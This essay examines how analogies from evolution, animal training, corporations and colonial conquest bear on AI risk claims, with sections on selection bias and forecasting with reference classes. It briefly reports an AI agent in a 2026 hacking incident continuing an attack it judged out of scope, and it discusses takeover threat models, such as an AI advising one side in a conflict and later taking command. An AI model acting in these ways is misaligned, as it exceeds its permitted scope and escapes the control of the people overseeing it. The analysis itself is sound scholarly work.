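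The same worry applies to corporations that replace their staff with AI. Stross notes that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half and have since been automating quickly. Each job that software takes over removes a person who might have refused an order. This is the analogy's most useful warning, because the companies that people have kept roughly under control were full of human employees.

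### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

Corporations usually gain power slowly, under laws that others enforce. Colonial conquest could be much faster, although chartered companies such as the East India Company were both corporations and colonizers. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo examined three conquests to see how a small force can take over a much larger society.

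Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor let Cortés in, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. Cortés then had to leave for the coast, where a Spanish force twice the size of his own had landed to arrest him for an illegal expedition. He defeated it and took the survivors into his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out, and he lost many of his men. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and the city fell that August.

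Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca Empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco. The Spanish installed a puppet ruler, who later rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. The Spanish did not control the whole region until 1572.

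The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped the king of Portugal plan to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons. He did not benefit from plague or civil war, though he often found allies in local conflicts.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Europeans were also good at strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for generations. He infers that an AI system somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion could take over without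 having miraculous weapons or being stronger than everyone else combined. It might begin by advising one side in a human conflict and later take command.

### Who did the fighting

The figure of 500 men is misleading. By Kokotajlo's own numbers, Spaniards made up little more than 1% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, and perhaps only half a percent. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that popular accounts largely leave out the native and African people who fought on the Spanish side. The people of Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never subdued, had their own reasons to want Tenochtitlan destroyed and saw the Spanish as useful reinforcements in an old war.

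Restall also denies that Cortés was a strategic genius. Looking for allies and seizing the local ruler were standard Spanish practice by then. This fits Kokotajlo's idea that experience mattered, but it makes exceptional cunning a less likely explanation. Restall attributes the conquest mostly to disease, divisions among native peoples and, to a lesser extent, steel weapons.

Kokotajlo accepts that allies were essential and says they support his argument, because a small force grows by winning allies. That is fair, but it narrows the lesson. A few hundred men prevailed in a war among much larger groups, each of which thought it could use them. The corresponding danger for AI is greatest when people are already fighting each other and each side wants help from a system it doesn't fully understand.

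The role of disease is harder to assess. Smallpox seems to have reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and it spread through Tenochtitlan only after the city had driven him out. So it can't explain how he captured the emperor, but it did strike before the final siege. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that the defenders still fielded a huge army. He said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading several histories hadn't changed his overall opinion.

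He may be right about the siege, but taking a city is different from ruling a country for three centuries. Epidemics killed native people for generations while settlers kept arriving from Spain, and the Tlaxcalans became steadily less able to resist the people they had helped. Kokotajlo himself suggests that disease may have allowed the Spanish to betray their allies after the victory. Afonso had no such help, and he took ports without conquering the empires behind them.

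### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo also considers whether he cherry-picked his cases. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing, but the stories of Cortés and Pizarro led him to look for a third like them, and he found it. This is a point in his favor, though anyone who looks for successful conquests will find some. Several other expeditions of similar size went badly, despite his claim that the conquistadors did not have many failures to set against their few successes.

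| Leader | European force | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, 1517 | About 110 | Yucatán | Maya warriors killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds. |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1513 | Over 1,000 | Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea | The attack failed, and the Portuguese never closed that trade route. |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, 1528 | About 300 | Florida | Four men reached Mexico eight years later. |
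| Hernando de Soto, 1539 | Over 600 | What is now the southeastern United States | He died in 1542, and about half his men got out, having conquered nothing. |

De Soto's case is the most informative of these. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he knew how to take a ruler hostage, and he brought several times as many men as Pizarro had. If weapons and experience were enough, he should have succeeded. He probably failed partly because the region had no single empire to take over. Cortés and Pizarro could each seize one man whom millions obeyed and recruit people who resented his rule. De Soto took chiefs hostage too, but each ruled only a small territory.

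Advance warning can also make a difference. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, its rulers already knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War. They made concessions, then rebuilt their army and industry on Western lines, and no foreign power colonized the country. The Aztecs and Incas had no comparable warning about the Spanish. People today have read a lot about how AI might take control, so in this respect they are closer to the Japanese. But Japan could buy foreign guns that fired where its soldiers aimed them, whereas people who used AI systems for protection would first need to know that those systems were on their side.

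These failures don't refute Kokotajlo's main point, that a takeover by a small force is less implausible than many people think. But they suggest that the outcome depended at least as much on the society under attack as on the attackers, which matters when estimating how likely a takeover is.

### Agents who disobeyed

The conquistadors arrived in Mexico wanting gold, land and status. Nobody there had shaped those aims, so the conquest is no evidence that people who build an AI system will accidentally give it a desire for power. It is relevant only to what might happen if a system had such a desire.

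The Spanish side of the same story is a better parallel for losing control. The governor of Cuba had given Cortés a commission to explore and trade, but came to distrust him and tried to withdraw it. Cortés sailed anyway, and by the time the governor's men came to arrest him, he was strong enough to defeat them. The governor lost control of an agent he had chosen himself, largely because he could not see what Cortés was doing or act quickly enough to stop him.

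The king of Spain kept some control over Cortés, who wrote to him directly and sent him treasure, hoping for royal approval. In 1535 the first viceroy arrived to govern Mexico in the king's name. Afonso likewise lost his post when rivals at the Portuguese court turned the king against him. These men could overthrow foreign rulers, but they still wanted titles and legal rights that only their own kings could grant, which gave the kings a way to control them. People could control an AI system in this way only if it wanted something that they alone could provide.

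## Stating a conclusion that the analogies share

People draw much the same warning from evolution, animal training, corporations and colonization: a powerful system can come to serve aims other than those of the people who made it or have to live with it. These can be two different groups. The governor of Cuba gave Cortés his commission, while the Aztecs had no part in choosing him. A warning loose enough to fit both is not very informative about either. Anyone who wants to count the analogies as agreeing has to write down a single claim and check each analogy against it.

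### One claim or several

Epidemiologists have a similar task when they combine studies with different flaws to find out what causes a disease. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) require all the approaches to address the same underlying causal question. Researchers must also allow for differences in when people were exposed to the suspected cause, and for how long.

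Even careful researchers can end up answering different questions when they use different methods. In *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) warn that the question of whether smoking in pregnancy causes depression in the child changes slightly with each method. Comparing siblings, for example, can test whether it matters that a mother smoked in one pregnancy and not in another, but not what happens in families where she smoked in all of them. They advise researchers to spell out the question for each method while planning the study.

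The difficulty grows when the evidence comes from very different sources. Stegenga's *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) compares results from petri dishes, mice and mathematical models to statements in different languages. Only background assumptions can translate the results into evidence about one hypothesis, and if those assumptions are implausible, it is hard to see why several kinds of evidence should be better than one. The AI analogies also need a lot of translation, which a bridging principle is meant to provide.

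The usual form of an analogical argument also allows an imprecise conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an argument concludes that the target has the source's feature Q "or some feature Q* similar to Q". This does little harm with a single analogy, but four analogies may each support a different Q*, and using one vague word for them all can make these features look the same.

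One can test whether an analogy supports a claim about AI by imagining that its source had turned out differently and asking whether the claim would then seem less likely. If the Brelands' pigs had gone on saving coins for years, we would have a little less reason to expect trained systems to drift away from their training, but just as much reason to think that a small army can bring down an empire. The pigs are therefore evidence for a claim about training, but their likelihood ratio for a claim about conquest is 1.

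### Four claims against four analogies

The table below applies this test to four claims that people often run together.

| Claim | Evolution | Animal training | Corporations | Colonization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training can leave goals that differ from the trainer's. | Supports: selection favored reproduction, and people want many other things. | Supports: pigs rooted with coins that they had earned food for carrying. | Silent: founders and laws set up a company, and nobody trains it by reward. | Silent: nobody in Mexico trained Cortés. |
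| Those goals show up only in new conditions. | Supports, weakly: contraception exposed a gap that had been hard to see, but modern people also grew up in new conditions. | Opposes: the pigs went wrong in the setting where they had learned the task. | Silent: a company's pursuit of revenue did not come from training. | Silent: the Spaniards wanted gold before they sailed. |
| A more capable party can take control from a less capable one. | Silent: selection is a process and had no control to lose. | Silent: the animals never became more capable than their trainers. | Supports: the East India Company came to rule much of India. | Supports: Cortés and Pizarro brought down empires, with a great deal of local help. |
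| Losing control is disastrous for the weaker party. | Silent: nothing can be a disaster for selection. | Silent: the Brelands lost a display, but they were the stronger party. | Opposes, weakly: people only partly control companies, and many are glad to have them. | Supports: the Aztecs and Incas lost their empires, although disease did much of the damage. |

In half of the cells, the analogy has no bearing on the claim, and no claim has more than two analogies in its favor. Evolution and animal training bear only on the two claims about goals, while corporations and colonization bear only on the two claims about control. The four analogies are therefore two pairs about different subjects, and do not all support the same conclusion as they had appeared to.

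Some of the entries are debatable. Markets arguably do train companies, since firms that earn too little go under, and that would change one cell from "silent" to "supports". The change would be reasonable, but it would require showing that markets gave companies aims their founders didn't have, and many founders wanted revenue from the start.

Other entries depend on a single word. The Brelands' chickens chased the ball only after their cage was gone, so animal training would support the claim about new conditions if it said "sometimes" instead of "only". "Leave" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that training creates a goal or that it fails to remove one. Selection gave people their desires, whereas the pigs already had an urge to root that training failed to remove. A developer worried about training that creates a goal would examine how the training scores behavior, while one worried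 about a goal that survives training would look at what the system had learned before the scoring began.

### Words that change meaning between rows

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* claims that a well-known argument about AI equivocates, using "intelligence" in two senses as if it had one. One premise holds that a superintelligence would be beyond human control, and the other that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. According to the paper, the first premise assumes general intelligence, while the second assumes only skill at reaching whatever goal one has. If so, the two premises can't be combined.

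Such shifts are easy to miss because people often leave their terms undefined. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left unstated about 40% of the definitions their arguments relied on. People can also seem to disagree when they don't. When the researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about AI and human relationships, about three quarters of the pairs did not contradict each other.

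"Misaligned" has at least two meanings. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes departing from a specified target, such as a developer's intentions, from producing harmful outcomes. The pigs departed from their trainers' intentions and hurt nobody else. A car company that resists seat belts may do exactly what its owners want and still get people killed. Saying that both cases "show misalignment" therefore uses one word for two different findings.

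Defining misalignment by harm also makes the claim hard to test. Großmann imagines that an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, the system would have done what people wanted. If Transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by results could call the system misaligned. To avoid this, Großmann recommends specifying the target before looking at the outcome.

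Even with the target fixed, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. An argument for catastrophe needs far worse misalignment, such as a system that gives much too little weight to people losing all their power. The evolution and pig analogies make some mismatch more likely, but neither gives a reason to expect one that large.

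The word "goal" is just as loose. The pigs had an urge, companies pursue revenue through the routines of their staff, and Cortés made plans. Grace contrasts a system that always does whatever best serves some fixed measure of value with weaker kinds of goal-seeking. A machine built from a huge number of reflexes might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it. It would have a goal in some sense but would be very unlikely to overthrow a government to get the house cleaner. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds a similar shift in the meaning of "agent", which can refer to a program that maps inputs to outputs or to something much closer to a person. Evidence that training leaves a system with stray urges is therefore weak evidence that the system will make plans.

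In the Aztec case, "takeover" means that foreigners seized the ruler and destroyed the capital. In the East India Company's case, it means that the company gained powers over decades, partly by force and partly under a charter that Parliament could amend. In arguments about AI, it often means that all of humanity loses power permanently. That has never happened, and even Spanish rule in Mexico ended after three centuries. Grace adds that control isn't zero-sum, so one party can gain some without another losing as much.

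A person can guard against this by replacing the word in each row of the table with what it means there. If the meanings differ, the analogies support different claims.

### What a vaguer claim gives up

Broadening a claim is the easiest way to find more analogies that support it. But a broader claim rules out less, so learning that it is true is less useful.

| Claim | Analogies in favor | What would count against it |
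|---|---|---|
| Powerful optimizers can cause harm. | All four | Nothing that could happen now |
| Things made or chosen for a purpose often end up serving another. | Three, and evolution if selection counts as having a purpose | A record in which such things nearly always served their purpose |
| Selecting or rewarding a learner for one result often leaves it pursuing another. | Evolution and animal training | A record in which learners nearly always pursued what the trainer had in mind |
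| AI systems often keep unintended goals after developers have tested and corrected them. | None directly | Capable AI systems that keep behaving well when nobody is checking |

An optimizer here is anything that pushes hard toward some result. All four analogies support the conclusion that powerful optimizers can cause harm, because that conclusion is almost empty. Companies and armies have already done harm, so the conclusion will stay true however well or badly developers control AI. Someone who expects AI to go well can accept it without changing her mind.

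Evidence for a vague claim may also add little support for a specific one. Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance that some AI system will do serious harm, and a 10% chance that one will take control from humanity, which is one form of serious harm. After considering the analogies, she raises her estimate for serious harm to 99%. If the analogies give her no information about which kind of harm to expect, her estimate for takeover rises only to 11%.

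Thorstad finds this problem in arguments that start from the claim that money and other resources are useful for almost any goal. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue those resources. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger one, that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The history of corporations is good evidence that many different agents seek money, but much weaker evidence that they would all rob a bank to get it.

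### Agreement and chains

An advocate could still combine the two halves of the table by using each analogy to support a different step of an argument. They might use evolution to argue that AI will have unintended goals, Cortés to argue that an AI system with such goals would take control, and the fate of the Aztecs to argue that this would be a disaster. The analogies don't support a shared claim here, and the conclusion depends on every step.

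Suppose each step has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. Now suppose instead that three analogies all bear on one claim, which starts at even odds, and that each would raise it to 70% by itself. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If they are conditionally independent, together they raise the odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Three judgments of 70% can thus lead to 34% or to 93%, depending on how the analogies fit together.

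Extra evidence for one step of a chain has only a limited effect on the whole. Even if further analogies made it certain that AI will have unintended goals, the chance that the whole chain holds would rise only to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

Chains are far more common than agreement in public argument. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI that Koçak and colleagues extracted, only 118, or 6.1%, rested on more than one chain of reasoning, and the typical chain had about five premises. The argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is also a chain. As Thorstad sets it out, it has six steps:

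1. People will become able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Evolution and animal training are relevant to the third step, and conquest mainly to the fifth. None of the four analogies is relevant to whether such systems are feasible.

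Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Analogies rarely supply conditional probabilities. The chain requires an estimate of how often an agent would seek power because of whatever stray goal its training left it with. Cortés's story doesn't provide that estimate, because he was ambitious from the start. An agent whose stray goal was collecting keys might never try to rule anyone.

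A low product can still be worrying. A 34% chance of disaster would be alarming, and that figure covers only one route to disaster. People could also lose control of AI by gradually handing over decisions to it, even if no system sought power.

### Possibility and likelihood

Two of the claims in the table of analogies are that something can happen, and one good case is enough to establish such a claim. Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor, for example, shows that a small force can seize the ruler of a much larger society. Agreement among analogies therefore matters very little for claims of possibility. A case from history refutes the objection that such things never happen, but it can't prove that the same thing is possible for AI.

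We no longer need analogies to pigs or contraception to show that a trained system can depart from what its developers intended, because AI itself now provides examples. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation organization METR into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the AI agents wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same.

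Claiming that something is likely requires some idea of how often it happens, including the cases where nothing went wrong. The analogies give much less support to their shared conclusions when "can" is replaced with "usually does". Most of the chickens in the Brelands' capsule task learned it, so animal training no longer supports the claim about goals, and human evolution is only one case. Most companies have remained subject to the law, and several expeditions like Cortés's failed. Grace adds that elephants are much cleverer than gnats and do not rule them. Each claim that had two analogies in its favor when it said "can" now has at most one, and the cases against it matter as much as those that support it.

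## Choosing which analogies to count, including those that disagree

The number of cases against a claim depends partly on who chose them. People usually bring up evolution, animal training, corporations and colonization to illustrate a worry they already have about AI, and nobody picked these cases at random from everything that resembles AI. If people would have mentioned only cases that fit the worry, we should expect those cases to agree.

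### Barnett's objection

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) lists ten comparisons people have used for AI, including octopuses, engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and the Terminator films. He argues that such comparisons give the impression of a worked-out model of AI where none exists, and that people pick them for the image they evoke. His main example is Ajeya Cotra's comparison of AI to a chimpanzee that may attack the people who raised it. He says a golden retriever would have been an equally valid comparison but would have undermined her point.

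Barnett similarly asks why we should compare AI training with the evolution of a species rather than with what one person learns in a lifetime. A growing brain also learns from rewards, so the second comparison is at least as natural. It would probably give a more mixed answer, since some children grow up with roughly the values their parents hoped for and others don't.

He accepts that analogies to chimpanzees and evolution can show that misaligned AI is possible, but objects to using them to show that it is plausible. For that purpose, he wants people to treat each case as one member of a reference class, a set of comparable cases whose outcomes indicate how often something happens. He wants them to look for every relevant case, whether or not it supports their argument. He thinks it would be better still to mostly drop the analogies and argue about AI directly.

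The golden retriever is a hand-picked case too. People have domesticated only a tiny share of animal species, and each took many generations, so the friendly dog is arguably less typical than the chimpanzee. But nobody has bred chimpanzees for good behavior, so they are also a poor match for AI. Exchanging examples like these doesn't show how often a powerful animal turns on those who raised it.

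In a reply to Barnett, David Manheim objected that Barnett had nothing better than analogies to offer. Barnett expects AI systems to join society gradually, as helpers that people have shaped for human roles, and he calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim answered that this forecast also rests on informal comparisons, but less openly, whereas with an analogy everyone can at least see what the argument is. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it doesn't make hand-picked analogies better evidence. Another commenter, RobertM, valued analogies because they quickly reveal where two people's pictures of AI differ, which they can do without supporting either picture.

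Chris Leong doubted that anyone was being unfair, because everybody accepts the analogies that seem relevant and rejects the rest. But people usually know which side an analogy favors before they judge its relevance, which makes it easy to find the unwelcome ones irrelevant. Leong also noted that Cotra and her interviewer had discussed an opposing picture, in which AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett replied that hardly any well-informed optimist thinks of AI that way. If he is right, a writer who presents both sides can still be selective by choosing a weak analogy for the other side.

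Leong suggested presenting analogies in pairs. A writer would give the comparison she favors, such as a chimpanzee, and a plausible alternative, such as a dog, then explain why hers is better or where AI falls between the two. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often something happens, but pairing takes little effort and requires the writer to justify her choice.

### What selection does to the evidence

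A small calculation shows how much hand-picking can matter. Suppose ten past cases bear on some claim about AI. Each would support the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, and would otherwise oppose it. Suppose also that the cases are conditionally independent. One case picked blindly that supports the claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Four such cases have a combined ratio of

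1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1.

Now suppose an advocate goes through all ten cases looking for four that support the claim, and mentions only those. Her audience learns that at least four of the ten support it. If the claim is true, the chance of this is about 94.5%. If the claim is false, it is still about 61.8%, because ten cases give her many chances to find four. The ratio is

0.945/0.618 ≈ 1.5.

Her four analogies together provide about as much evidence as a single one picked blindly. The audience hears the same four stories either way, so they can't judge how much the agreement counts as evidence unless they know how she found them.

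The next table shows how each way of finding cases would affect a reader's probability for the claim, starting from 20%.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four cases picked blindly all support the claim. | 5.1 | 56% |
| An advocate searched ten cases and found at least four that support it. | 1.5 | 28% |
| An advocate searched twenty cases and found at least four that support it. | 1.02 | 20% |
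| Of all ten cases, four support it and six oppose it. | 0.44 | 10% |
| Of all ten cases, seven support it and three oppose it. | 5.1 | 56% |

The second and fourth rows could describe the same facts. The advocate's four cases are real, but the six she left out outweigh them, so a reader who saw all ten should become less confident in the claim. In the last row, three cases oppose the claim, but the evidence is as strong as that from four blind picks that all agree. A list with some disagreement can therefore be much better evidence than a unanimous list chosen in an unknown way.

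The numbers are invented, and real cases differ in how much they reveal. But the pool of comparisons for AI is large. Many of the 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's review have no bearing on whether people can control AI, but history and biology have plenty of others that do. Someone who wants four examples of almost any pattern will therefore find them.

An advocate can choose analogies one-sidedly without being dishonest. Someone who worries about losing control of AI will remember Cortés more easily than an expedition that came to nothing. Historians and journalists also write more about disasters than about uneventful successes, so the available examples are skewed toward disasters before the advocate begins to search.

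### Analogies that disagree

A dissenting analogy is a comparable source case that points against the conclusion. For example, dogs count against the claim that a creature people have shaped will usually turn on them. Jacob Stegenga, whose 2009 paper compared results from different methods to statements in different languages, thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to conflicting evidence. Arguments from agreement work best when all the evidence points the same way, but scientists with several kinds of evidence often find that they conflict. His example is influenza, where some kinds of evidence suggest that it spreads mainly through the air and others that it spreads mainly by contact, so advice to trust what the methods agree on doesn't help a doctor.

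Stegenga distinguishes two kinds of discord. Evidence is inconsistent when one method supports a claim and another supports its denial. It is incongruent when the methods address such different questions that it is hard to say whether they agree. Among the AI analogies, colonization and corporations are partly inconsistent on whether losing control is disastrous, while evolution and colonization are incongruent because they bear on different questions. A record with only "for" and "against" columns will misplace cases that don't bear on the claim, so it needs a third column for them.

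Inconsistent cases can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose three independent cases each double the odds on a claim and two dissenting cases each halve them. Then

2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 2,

so the five cases together are worth one supporting case. Stegenga's complaint is that no agreed method exists for setting such numbers when the evidence is of very different kinds. That is true here as well. Still, rough numbers that include the dissenters are less misleading than a count of supporters.

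A difference serious enough to exclude an analogy that disagrees must also exclude any supporting analogy with the same flaw. For example, someone might discount the golden retriever because breeders worked on dogs for thousands of years before anyone relied on them. That is a real difference from AI, but if breeding history matters that much, it also counts against the chimpanzee, which nobody bred at all.

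A case that doesn't fit the others can be more useful when people keep it on the list and ask why it turned out differently. Hernando de Soto's failure in North America, where there was no single ruler to capture, makes it less likely that a small force usually wins. It also suggests a narrower claim, that a small force is most dangerous to a society where millions obey one person. Because this claim came from the cases on the list, people would have to test it on expeditions they hadn't looked at when they thought of it.

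### Making a list before knowing the score

The way to avoid picking only favorable analogies is to decide which ones count before finding out which side they help. The first step is to state the claim so that some cases could contradict it. "Small forces can conquer large societies" won't do, because no failure contradicts it. A better version is "Small forces that land among much larger populations usually take control of them."

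The second step is to write rules for which cases belong on the list. The rules must not depend on the outcome, even indirectly. For example, "conquests by small forces" excludes every failure, because a failed expedition is not a conquest.

This mistake is also easy to make in less obvious ways, such as by listing only expeditions that tried to conquer someone. Cortés would qualify, but Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, whose men the Maya defeated in 1517, arguably would not, because he had come to explore. Yet Cortés also sailed with a commission to explore and trade, and nobody knows what Hernández de Córdoba would have attempted if his landings had gone well. A force that loses its first battle seldom gets far enough to count as attempting a conquest, so a rule based on intent ends up excluding failures. A rule that counts every armed landing by more than a hundred men would include both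 expeditions.

The rules must also define what counts as one case. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, then failed at Aden in 1513. He is one success if each case is a career, but two successes and a failure if each case is an attack.

People often disagree about which class a new case belongs to. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* describes what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own class is the obvious one. For instance, one person might predict the effects of the internet by looking at the invention of agriculture, and another by looking at television. Neither has a way to persuade the other, so the argument ends only when one of them quits.

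*The Outside View isn't magic* suggests that arguments over which comparison to use end once people have a model that explains the pattern. Its example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An education minister who plans to reward schools for higher test scores should expect trouble, whether schools are more like factories or hospitals. For AI analogies, this means basing the inclusion rules on the mechanism in the bridging principle. If the claim is that rewarding a measure corrupts it, the list should contain cases in which someone rewarded a measure, whether the learner was a pig, a pupil or a sales team. The essay is too optimistic if it means that all dispute ends there, since people can still disagree about whether AI training contains the mechanism, though evidence about AI can help to answer that question.

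The third step is to list the cases before judging how they turned out. This is difficult with famous cases because their outcomes are already well known. Most people who have heard of Pizarro, for example, know what happened to the Incas. A better approach is to start from a catalog compiled for another purpose, such as a register of chartered companies or a shipping record of expeditions, and include every entry that meets the rules. Someone who doesn't know what the list is for can then judge the outcomes.

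The fourth step is to have other people add cases, especially people who expect the opposite result. The *analogy bank for ai safety* is one attempt at this, an open spreadsheet where anyone can add an analogy and points for and against it. An open sheet contains more varied cases than one author would remember, but its contributors may share an outlook, and without inclusion rules it still collects whatever comes to mind. Animal trainers and historians of trade would be worth asking, because they know many more cases than AI researchers do and few of them have a stake in the answer.

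Much of this work remains to be done for expeditions. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are the usual examples of success, while Hernández de Córdoba, Narváez and de Soto are well-known failures. People found the first three by looking for successes and the other three by looking for exceptions, so the even split reflects how long people looked for each kind, not how often such expeditions succeed. Even a complete and fair list would not protect against an error that all its cases share.

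### The Korean analogy in 1965

Political leaders rarely do any of this, even when the decision is important. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to send large numbers of American ground troops to Vietnam. They had several precedents in mind. At a meeting that July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared staying out to the weakness Britain and France had shown Hitler at Munich.

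Khong concludes that the Korean War influenced Johnson most. It made the conflict in Vietnam look like one country invading another, and it made it seem that American troops could save the South. It also gave a reason for caution, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced too far north. Johnson chose a ground war in the South and limited the bombing of the North, as someone thinking of Korea would.

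George Ball, a senior State Department official, offered France's war in Vietnam as a dissenting analogy. France had fought in the same country against much the same enemy and had lost at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Ball also pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and the support of the United Nations, while South Vietnam had neither. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered with a memo arguing that the French comparison did not hold. The advisers who favored war scrutinized the Korean comparison much less.

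A single decision can't show how often relying on one favored analogy misleads people. Some historians also suspect that leaders cite the past mainly to defend what they have already decided. Khong replies that Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade, and that the Korean analogy explains why they chose the option they did over harsher and milder ones. Still, Korea's influence is easier to establish than what would have happened if the advisers had considered more analogies. Experiments are more useful for answering that second question.

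### Tests of more careful methods

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure much like the one above. An expert lists as many analogies as she can, rates how similar each is to the current case, and notes which possible outcome each one matches. An administrator then works out a forecast from her answers. For a pay dispute, she might list three past strikes, two that ended in a compromise and one in defeat for the union. Because someone else turns the list into a forecast, she can't drop the strike that doesn't fit her hunch.

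The experts predicted the decisions made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, slightly better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the one they rated closest. Working together made no difference to the experts' accuracy.

The experts weren't assigned direct experience, and those who had it may have known more about such conflicts in general. The 60% is therefore weaker evidence for the procedure than the gain from 32% to 46%, which still left more than half of the forecasts wrong.

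Two tests in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) favor using a broad list of analogies, with closer cases counting for more, over a few familiar ones. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies did better than a few that the decision maker happened to know. In a study of film revenue, a method that used a reference class and took into account each past case's similarity produced better forecasts than regression, the standard statistical technique for fitting an equation to past data.

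*Bias Busters*, a McKinsey Quarterly article that Lovallo co-wrote, describes one such exercise. A private-equity team first forecast the return on one of its investments step by step, using only the plan for that investment. The median estimate was about 50%. The team then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that its estimate was more than double what the most similar investments had earned. The investment might have been exceptional, but the team would now have to explain why.

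Investors and film studios may not use the many past cases available to them. McKinsey Quarterly reports that the head of a major studio said he typically used one comparable film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two. Lack of time can't be the reason, because a much harder list took one person little more than 36 hours. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former special-forces officer, compiled 53 past counterinsurgency wars that resembled the war in Iraq, with the strategy and result of each. He and his colleagues used the list to advise on changes in American strategy.

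### Forecasting without close precedents

All these tests involved pay disputes, investments or films, which have many close precedents because they are common and the people involved want much the same things each time. A list of cases for advanced AI would have to include ones that resemble it much less closely.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, come closer to this situation. They asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government programs in a European country that had tried nothing like them. One paid students up to €400 toward a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgment, and twenty used a simplified version of structured analogies. Ten answered a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise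 their own. The last five met in person, where they listed and rated analogies individually before agreeing on a forecast.

| Method | Number of experts | Improvement on unaided judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified structured analogies | 20 | 8.4% |
| Delphi survey | 10 | 27% |
| Group discussion, with analogies | 5 | 54.4% |

The experts who worked alone with analogies could recall only about one each on average, and some recalled none. Those who recalled two or three seemed to do better. The simplified version also let the experts make the final forecast themselves, so they could list an inconvenient case and then ignore it. Either fact might explain the small gain. The group's result is more striking, but it comes from one conversation among five people and conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration did not help.

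Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami later repeated the comparison with more groups in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked what share of its scientific objectives it would achieve. There were five possible answers, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The share who chose correctly was 22.6% for students working unaided, 27.3% for students using analogies, and 57.1% for groups that pooled their analogies.

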